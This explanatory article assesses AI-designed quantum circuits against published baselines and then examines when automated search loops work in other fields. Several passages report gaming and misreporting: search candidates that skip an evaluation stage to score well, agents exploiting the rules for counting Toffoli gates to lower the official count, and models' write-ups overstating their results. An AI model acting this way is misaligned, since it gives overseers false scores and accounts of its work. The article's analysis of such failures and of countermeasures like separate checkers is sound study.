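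### Seven tasks or eight

Anthropic's summary is less precise than the paper. It mentions eight specifications and then says that Claude found designs that "improve on the best published circuits", so a reader could easily conclude that all eight improved on both counts. The paper claims this for only seven. The exception is point addition, where Claude's circuit uses 97 more qubits than Luo's.

The stronger claim would be true if the baseline were Litinski's 2023 circuit, the one in which Papa found cleanup errors. That circuit uses more than eight million Toffoli gates and, by Schrottenloher's account, about twice as many qubits as the 2026 designs. Claude's circuit uses far fewer of both. But by October 2026 Litinski's was no longer the best published circuit, so the paper's wording is more reliable.

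### What makes a fair baseline

Age matters a lot here, because point addition moved quickly in 2026. Babbush and colleagues reduced both the gates and the qubits of Litinski's design by a factor of two to three. Schrottenloher's table shows another 11% off the gate counts, with 1.5% more qubits. (The abstract puts the reduction at between 6.5% and 10%.)

A public competition called ecdsa.fail produced a larger improvement. It started soon after Google's announcement, used the simulator and tests that Google had released, and was open to anyone who could submit a better circuit for secp256k1. The software checked each entry in seconds and ranked it by its number of gates and qubits. According to Khattar and colleagues, more than 100 people took part, most without a background in quantum computing, and they used AI coding agents to cut the Toffoli counts by roughly half.

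If a contest entry halved the gates in Google's gate-saving circuit without adding qubits, it would score about 1.5 billion, well under half the score of Claude's 935-qubit design. A comparison limited to research papers would miss such an entry. Claude's design would still keep its place on the trade-off curve unless the entry also used 935 qubits or fewer. Contest results also need some care, because Crichigno and Flammia found that searches had tuned circuits to the contest's test inputs.

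It is less clear whether any contestant had used Bernstein and Yang's divstep method before October. Claude was not the only one to think of trying it, since one programmer's public notes on building a circuit for the same curve list both a textbook and a refined version among the methods to implement. But the notes don't establish that any competitive entry used it. Gu and colleagues claim only that the method had been impractical in reversible circuits, which would be consistent with earlier attempts that failed or scored badly.

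The comparison also depends on what the baseline's designer was trying to minimize. Claude's search was rewarded for a low product of qubits and gates, and it reached 3.75 billion against Luo's 59 billion. But a designer who wants as few qubits as possible will accept many extra gates to remove one, so beating Luo on that product is weak evidence of better design. The strong evidence is that Claude's circuit came within 12% of Luo's qubit count with a seventeenth of the gates.

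Failure budgets can also distort a comparison. Claude's budget saved roughly a tenth of the gates in point addition, a saving unavailable to a designer who insists on an exact circuit. Schrottenloher's circuits are not exact either. They and Google's had no failures in tests on 10,000 random inputs, from which Schrottenloher gives a failure probability of at most 2⁻¹³·³, or about 0.01%. That bound is somewhat optimistic, because a circuit that fails on 0.01% of inputs would have a 37% chance of passing such a test. 10,000 successes give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.03%.

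| True failure rate | Chance of passing 10,000 tests with no failures | Chance of passing 100,000 tests with at most 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 37% | 99.8% |
| 0.02% | 14% | 56% |
| 0.03% | 5% | 3.5% |

The right-hand column shows the Harvard and Anthropic test. Both tests reject most circuits that fail on 0.03% of inputs, but Claude's was more lenient at lower failure rates. A circuit that truly fails on 0.01% of inputs would almost always have passed Claude's test and would usually have failed the Harvard and Anthropic test.

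Claude's evaluator was stricter in another respect because it simulates the gates themselves. Schrottenloher's simulation saves time by replacing exact building blocks such as adders with ordinary arithmetic, so it would not detect a wrong gate inside an adder. The adders are mostly well-known published designs, so this difference is unlikely to change the ranking.

The same questions apply to the seven other tasks. A 39-fold gain would be remarkable if several groups had already worked on the earlier circuit, but much less so if that circuit was a rough first design. Kohli describes Google DeepMind results from a single project in which the gains were 1.4-fold for parallel search, 11-fold for a fusion simulation and 290-fold for quantum arithmetic. The same kind of system produced all three, so the size of a gain depends on the task and its baseline as much as on the designer.

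Sharma and Lau built their own baselines for their financial contracts because published estimates count different operations and define accuracy differently. These baselines have the same inputs, outputs and precision targets as the new circuits. The new circuits' scores were lower than the baselines' by a factor of 2.39 for the three-asset contract and 4.84 for a currency-style contract that ends once its payments reach a target. These gains are much smaller than the factor of 39, but they are easier to interpret. However, the same team built both the baselines and the new circuits, which weakens the comparison.

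### From logical to physical savings

To see what these logical counts might mean for a machine, start with the whole attack on a 256-bit curve. With tables of 2¹⁶ points, each addition handles 16 bits of input, so 512 bits would take 32 additions. Schrottenloher, following Google's team, replaces the first with a table lookup and leaves the last three to an ordinary computer, which brings the number down to 28:

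total Toffoli gates = 28 × (gates per addition + 196,608)

The table applies this formula to three of the circuits, assuming that Luo's and Claude's would fit into the same scheme. The last column uses the magic-state factory from the section on scoring, which supplies one Toffoli gate about every 138 microseconds.

| Circuit | Toffoli gates in the full attack | Logical qubits | Time with one factory |
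|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 2.0 billion | 854 | 3.1 days |
| Claude | 118 million | 951 | 4.5 hours |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 58 million | 1,462 | 2.2 hours |

Claude's version needs 511 fewer logical qubits than Schrottenloher's. Iceberg Quantum gives a figure of 150 physical qubits per logical qubit for its design, which would make the saving about 77,000 physical qubits. The real saving could be smaller because Claude's circuit has twice as many gates. Each gate must be more reliable for the whole run to succeed, and stronger error correction takes more physical qubits. Adding the same amount of factory space to both circuits would also widen Schrottenloher's lead on the score.

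Circuit design is also only one source of progress. In 2021, Gidney and Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA number would take 20 million physical qubits, and a later paper by Gidney lowered the estimate to about a million. Schrottenloher attributes a factor of about four in this reduction to better logical circuits and the remaining factor of about five to better physical implementation. A large gain in one logical routine can therefore produce a much smaller gain for the whole machine. Anthropic says that improvements like Claude's could bring practical quantum computers sooner than expected. That is plausible for applications in which one of these eight routines dominates, but circuit counts alone are not enough to estimate a date.

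### Work since October

Outside researchers have mostly extended the method to new problems. Crichigno and Flammia, whose paper appeared at about the same time, restate the result as seven of eight but did not test the circuits. They agree with the premise that agents can be trusted to design circuits when an ordinary computer can check them. 林 provided useful scrutiny by reading the public results and rules, but did not rerun the work.

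Sharma and Lau, at Singapore Management University, come closest to testing the method independently. They included an HHL angle task as a calibration alongside their financial contracts. They make no claim about how reliable the search is in general.

When they changed the assets' volatilities and correlation, their adaptation of the three-asset circuit lost its advantage over the reference. A new search recovered only a 1.35-fold gain. The Harvard and Anthropic circuits could likewise lose their advantage at a different size or precision and need another search.

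Li and colleagues reduced the number of Toffoli gates needed to factor RSA-2048 to below one billion. They cite another November paper that reduces the gate count for the same problem, so the new baselines may soon be outdated too.

A more open comparison is under way for the Reed–Solomon decoder. Google has started a contest on the competition site Kaggle, with $150,000 in prizes, and one of its three problems is a decoder for DQI. Khattar and colleagues say their own runs with AI agents have already produced significant improvements over the published baselines. They have published digital fingerprints of their best solutions and will release the solutions when the contest ends, so anyone will be able to confirm that Google did not alter them. The contest fixes the problem size and the distribution of its verifier's test inputs, so a direct comparison with Claude's decoder would require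 both to be the same for the two circuits.

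## When a propose-and-evaluate loop works in other fields

Nothing in the loop itself is specific to quantum circuits. Whether it will work on another problem depends on five questions:

- Can the model write its candidates as code?
- Is the check fast and automatic?
- Does the score rise by degrees?
- Can a candidate pass the check without solving the problem?
- Does the specification capture what people want?

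Some of the best-documented trials outside quantum computing come from computer systems research, the study of networks, databases and data centres. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for faster or less expensive algorithms using OpenEvolve, the search software the circuit group also used. Their follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), reports a gain over an existing design on nine of ten tasks. Each search ran for 100 rounds, took between one and eight hours and cost at most $30.

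Some of those gains are hard to repeat. The list gives a 7% improvement for a task involving cooperating AI agents. But when the group ran three search programs three times each with GPT-5, a 2025 model, the average scores were between 0.27 and 0.33, compared with 0.38 for the human design.

A successful search also speeds up only part of a project. In a survey of 31 PhD students, designing and evaluating algorithms took up about 42% of research time. If a loop eliminated that work, the other 58% would remain, and projects would finish about 1.7 times as fast.

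### Code that a program can check quickly

Circuits meet the first condition because a Python program can build one. Load balancers meet it too. Some large language models consist of many specialized parts, called experts, spread over many GPUs (the chips that run the model), and a balancer decides which GPU holds which expert. One of the searches produced a balancer that takes 1.51 milliseconds, while an AI company's unpublished version takes 19.5 milliseconds and spreads the load no more evenly. Google DeepMind (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve rewrote an arithmetic circuit for an AI chip in Verilog, a language chip designers use. The rewrite had to pass correctness checks before the company adopted it.

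The loop does not always work well, even when the candidates are code. A consensus protocol, for example, is a program that keeps copies of data on many machines in agreement, and a change to it can affect stored data, network messages and the detection of failed machines all at once. Cheng and colleagues found that current search programs do poorly on such problems and do better when the part to be changed is small and separate from the rest. A research proposal does not meet the condition at all, because an evaluator cannot run it.

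The load balancer also has a fast check. Its simulator is 168 lines long, and a search of 100 rounds took about five hours, or three minutes per round. Compressing the weights of a language model can take more than 12 hours per round, so 100 consecutive rounds would take at least 50 days.

A cascade of evaluators can help when checks are slow. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates and the full test takes 12 hours. Testing them all one after another would take 500 days. If a one-minute approximation first rejects 95% of them, the full tests take 25 days and the approximation takes less than one. However, the approximation will also reject any good design it scores too low.

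Quantum error-correcting codes are a borderline case. A program can count a code's qubits immediately, but the code's quality also depends on its distance, the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored data without detection. IBM's "gross code" from 2024 uses 144 data qubits and has a distance of 12. Proving that distance by brute force would mean ruling out every combination of 11 errors, and there are about 9 quadrillion ways to choose 11 qubits out of 144.

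Searching at random for a harmful combination of errors is much faster, but it only gives an upper limit on the distance. If the search finds an undetected combination of 12 errors, the distance is at most 12, but failing to find a smaller one is weak evidence that none exists. A search that used this estimate as its score would tend to favour codes whose weak points are hard to find at random. Some exact methods do better than brute force, and a search should use one on its best candidates.

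### Scores that rise by degrees

The balancer's score is the average of two numbers, one for how evenly it spreads the load and one for its speed, so even a slight improvement raises it. An attempt to prove a theorem usually gets no score until the proof is complete. The circuit search combined both kinds of scoring. A working circuit got a better score for every gate it saved, but a circuit that failed its tests got no score.

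Even with a gradual score, good ideas can look bad at first. The best balancer deals out the experts in a zigzag. Take eight experts with loads from 8 down to 1, and two GPUs that take turns:

| Order of picks | Loads on GPU A | Loads on GPU B | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B, A, B, A, B | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 20 and 16 |
| A, B, B, A, A, B, B, A | 8, 5, 4, 1 | 7, 6, 3, 2 | 18 and 18 |

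When the zigzag first appeared in the search, it did not help and sometimes made the balance worse. It helped only once the program used it at several stages of the placement. A search that kept only immediate improvements would probably have discarded it.

### How a search exploits its evaluator

A candidate's score reflects both its real quality and any error the evaluator makes. Picking the highest score favours both good candidates and overrated ones, and the effect grows with the number of candidates.

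Random error is the simpler case. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, and each measurement is typically off by 1%. The one that scores highest will appear about 2.5% better than average. With 1,000 candidates, the apparent gain rises to about 3.2%. Measuring the winner again removes this false gain.

A gap in the evaluator's rules is worse, because the winning candidate will get the same wrong score every time. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 happens to use the gap. A person who tries ten designs has a 0.1% chance of running into it, but a search that tries 10,000 has a 63% chance. If using the gap also gives a very good score, the search will keep that candidate and build new ones from it. This can happen without the model intending to cheat.

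Cheng and colleagues saw this in a search for programs that detect failures in multi-agent systems. Some candidates skipped one stage of the evaluation and still got high scores. Another task was to schedule jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. When the group tested candidates on only one pattern of availability, the resulting programs did worse on other patterns.

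Held-out tests, which the search never sees, are a good defence against that second problem. They don't help with a skipped stage if the same evaluator runs them, because the candidate can skip the stage again. To catch a skipped stage, the researchers need a separate checker, preferably one that works differently. If two checkers each miss 1 invalid design in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1 in 10,000. In practice they often share mistakes, since people usually write both from the same specification.

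A person who reads a winning program may notice a problem that no one thought to test for, such as a skipped stage. The systems researchers could understand all their winning programs, partly because the code was short. A person can't read four million gates one by one but can read the Python program that produces them. It makes sense to focus on the winners, since they are the candidates most likely to have benefited from a mistake.

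Researchers can also block some shortcuts in advance. Cheng and colleagues advise restricting which parts of the code the model may edit. In an earlier paper, they recommend adversarial tests and several separate measurements, so that a candidate can't succeed by doing well on only one measurement.

### When the specification is wrong

Point addition has a mathematically defined right answer, but in many other problems someone has to decide how much weight to give each goal. The search will then optimize for exactly those weights, even if they don't reflect what that person wanted.

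One of the systems tasks involves databases that send each row of a table to a language model. If consecutive rows begin with the same text, the model can reuse earlier work, so a program reorders the table to raise the share of reused text, called the hit rate. The program also has to be fast. The score, where higher is better, is

score = 0.95 × hit rate + 0.05 × 1 / (1 + running time)

The hit rate counts for far more than running time in the formula, although Cheng and colleagues describe the two as equally weighted. If running time is in seconds, cutting it from 3 to 1 adds 0.0125 to the score, as much as raising the hit rate by 1.3 percentage points. Slowness can lower the score by at most 0.05, so a search could accept a very slow program that raised the hit rate by about five percentage points, even if the reordering took longer than it saved. But this search found a program about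 three times as fast with a similar hit rate, so the weighting did no visible harm.

A specification can also contain too much advice. In a search for ways to schedule database transactions, hints about grouping them led to weaker designs, and without those hints the search found a method that was 30% faster. But in the load-balancing task, the group thought a few hints would have prevented many wasted rounds. They recommend trying several levels of detail and adding hints when a search gets stuck.

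### Checking by proof

The circuit group's evaluator works only on circuits it can follow one input at a time. Small circuits of other types can run on today's quantum processors. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve suggested circuits for Google's Willow chip that had a tenth of the error of earlier optimized circuits. But many useful programs need thousands of logical qubits, and no existing computer, quantum or classical, can run them.

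For these programs, Google DeepMind's November project replaced testing with proof. The researchers write each specification in Lean, leaving blanks for the number of work qubits, the circuit, its cost, and proofs that the circuit and the stated cost are correct. Agents running on the company's Gemini 4 Carbon model fill in the blanks.

The proofs use a method called Hoare logic. It starts from what must be true at the end of a program and works backwards, one operation at a time, to find what must be true at the start. The small circuit from the first section, which flips r when a, b and c are all 1, is a good example:

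| Point in the circuit | What must be true of w | What must be true of r |
|---|---|---|
| After the third Toffoli gate | 0 | Flipped if a, b and c are all 1 |
| Before the third | a AND b | Flipped if a, b and c are all 1 |
| Before the second | a AND b | Unchanged |
| Before the first | 0 | Unchanged |

The last row requires only that w start at 0, which it does, so the circuit is correct for every input. Without the third gate, the same reasoning would require w to equal "a AND b" at the start. That is false when a and b are both 1, so the proof would fail. For quantum programs in general, the proof uses a number between 0 and 1 to measure how fully a state meets a condition, instead of true or false, but the backward reasoning is the same.

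As in the circuit project, a separate program makes the final check. It rejects any proof that has unfinished steps or relies on extra assumptions, and it confirms that the proved cost matches the claimed cost. The check also lets teams of agents build on each other's designs without having to trust them. On average across the three scientific simulations, Shirobokov, Kohli and colleagues attribute 61% of the savings to a team's own ideas, 24% to the scheduled conferences and 15% to the shared wiki.

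The costs below are qubits multiplied by T gates.

| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine of a 25-bit number | At least 108 million | 370,000 | 290-fold |
| A fast particle in fusion fuel | 5.42 quadrillion | 459 trillion | 11.8-fold |
| A molecule reacting to light | 4.98 quadrillion | 606 trillion | 8.2-fold |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 trillion | 437 billion | 2.5-fold |

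A fifth task, searching a list with several queries at once, is measured in rounds of queries instead. In the 17 November version of the paper, the gain is up to 2.57-fold for finding every marked item. The result holds for all sufficiently long lists, and no simulation could test that.

The baselines differ a lot in strength. The arcsine circuit is compared with a 2018 design that is also less accurate. According to a footnote in the paper, a newer method could cut that baseline's resource use by up to a factor of three, which would bring the gain closer to 100-fold. For the enzyme, however, the team strengthened the baseline before comparing. The best published figure for resource use was 2.26 trillion, and comparing against that would have given a gain of about fivefold.

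### What proof adds to testing

The arcsine task shows how much each method contributed, because the agents used both. They first searched among circuits that a simulator can test in seconds, of the same restricted type that the circuit group used. That produced a circuit with a cost of about 498,000. Continuing in Lean, they reached 415,000 with gates that the simulator could still have handled, and then 370,000 with gates that it could not. (The paper's main text credits the 415,000 to the first search, its appendix to the second.)

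According to the appendix, fast testing accounts for about a 217-fold gain and the work in Lean for a further 1.35-fold. When a quick test exists, it can therefore produce most of the gain. The three simulations and the list search had no quick test, so their whole gain depended on proof.

| | Random testing | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Seconds per candidate | An agent has to write a proof for each design |
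| Coverage | The sampled inputs, on circuits that are easy to simulate | Every input in the specification, on circuits of any size |
| Errors that get through | Rare failures and inputs that the sample misses | Mistakes in the specification or the rules for counting cost |
| After a failure | An input that shows what went wrong | Often unclear whether the design or the proof is at fault |

Coverage matters even for the arcsine, which has only about 17 million possible inputs. The circuit adds its answer to a register that may already hold any 25-bit number, so there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion, and the proof covers all of them.

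Proofs can be very long. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes agents that wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections in the messaging app Signal. That project covered real software down to its machine instructions, so a single circuit should need much less. Length was still a problem in the quantum project. Results with smaller savings than usual can go on its wiki if the proof is at least 20% shorter, partly because long proofs no longer fit in an agent's working memory.

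A proof can be valid at every step and still not protect against a bad specification. Some agents exploited the rules for counting Toffoli gates, which lowered the official count without improving the circuit. The researchers had to notice the problem and change the rules.

Specifications also limit what a search can find. In the fusion task, a circuit only has to be correct for states that electrons can actually be in. Two electrons with the same spin can't occupy the same point, so a point can hold at most two electrons, with opposite spins. The number of simulation steps grows with the total strength of the interactions the circuit must allow for, and ruling out impossible states makes that total much smaller. This was central to the redesign that produced most of the fusion saving.

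For the molecule that reacts to light, the specification required correct results for every state, including impossible ones, because the baseline did the same. So the agents couldn't use the electrons' restriction here. Matching the baseline made the comparison fair, but it may have ruled out a better circuit.

### Goals that are easy and hard to measure

Research on AI itself includes both kinds of goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

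The term "well-characterized" in the title matters because the agents had a measurement for each fault before they started. Claude also had a measurement for its circuits, but the agents' measurements are less reliable. Claude could count the gates in a circuit directly, whereas a model that scores well on a test for deception may have become more honest or may only have learned to behave well in situations like those in the test.

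Being able to measure results doesn't guarantee success, however. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars running experiments and measuring the results. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a model that can redesign a quantum circuit can still do badly on another problem with a numerical score.

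One possible reason is the price of each experiment. If a training run costs $50 (an invented figure), $5,000 pays for 100 runs, while Claude ran 403 million simulations for its decoder. But cost can't be the only obstacle, because two newer models that already knew of the human method did better and still did not fully solve the task. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, which is a good reason to have a separate evaluator measure how well a method works.

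Many decisions in research have no such evaluator. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, chance alone could move a score by about ten points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test that November. Two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

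People may use a model as the evaluator when they have no other way to score candidates, but its accuracy limits how fast the search progresses. Suppose a search makes 100 choices between a better and a worse proposal, and each choice moves it one step forward or back. An evaluator that is right 77% of the time moves the search forward by 54 steps on average, and one that is right 60% of the time moves it forward by 20. At 50%, the search makes no progress on average, however many proposals the model writes. Running the same evaluator several times helps only if its mistakes vary. If it consistently rates a certain style of proposal higher, the search will produce more and more proposals in that style.
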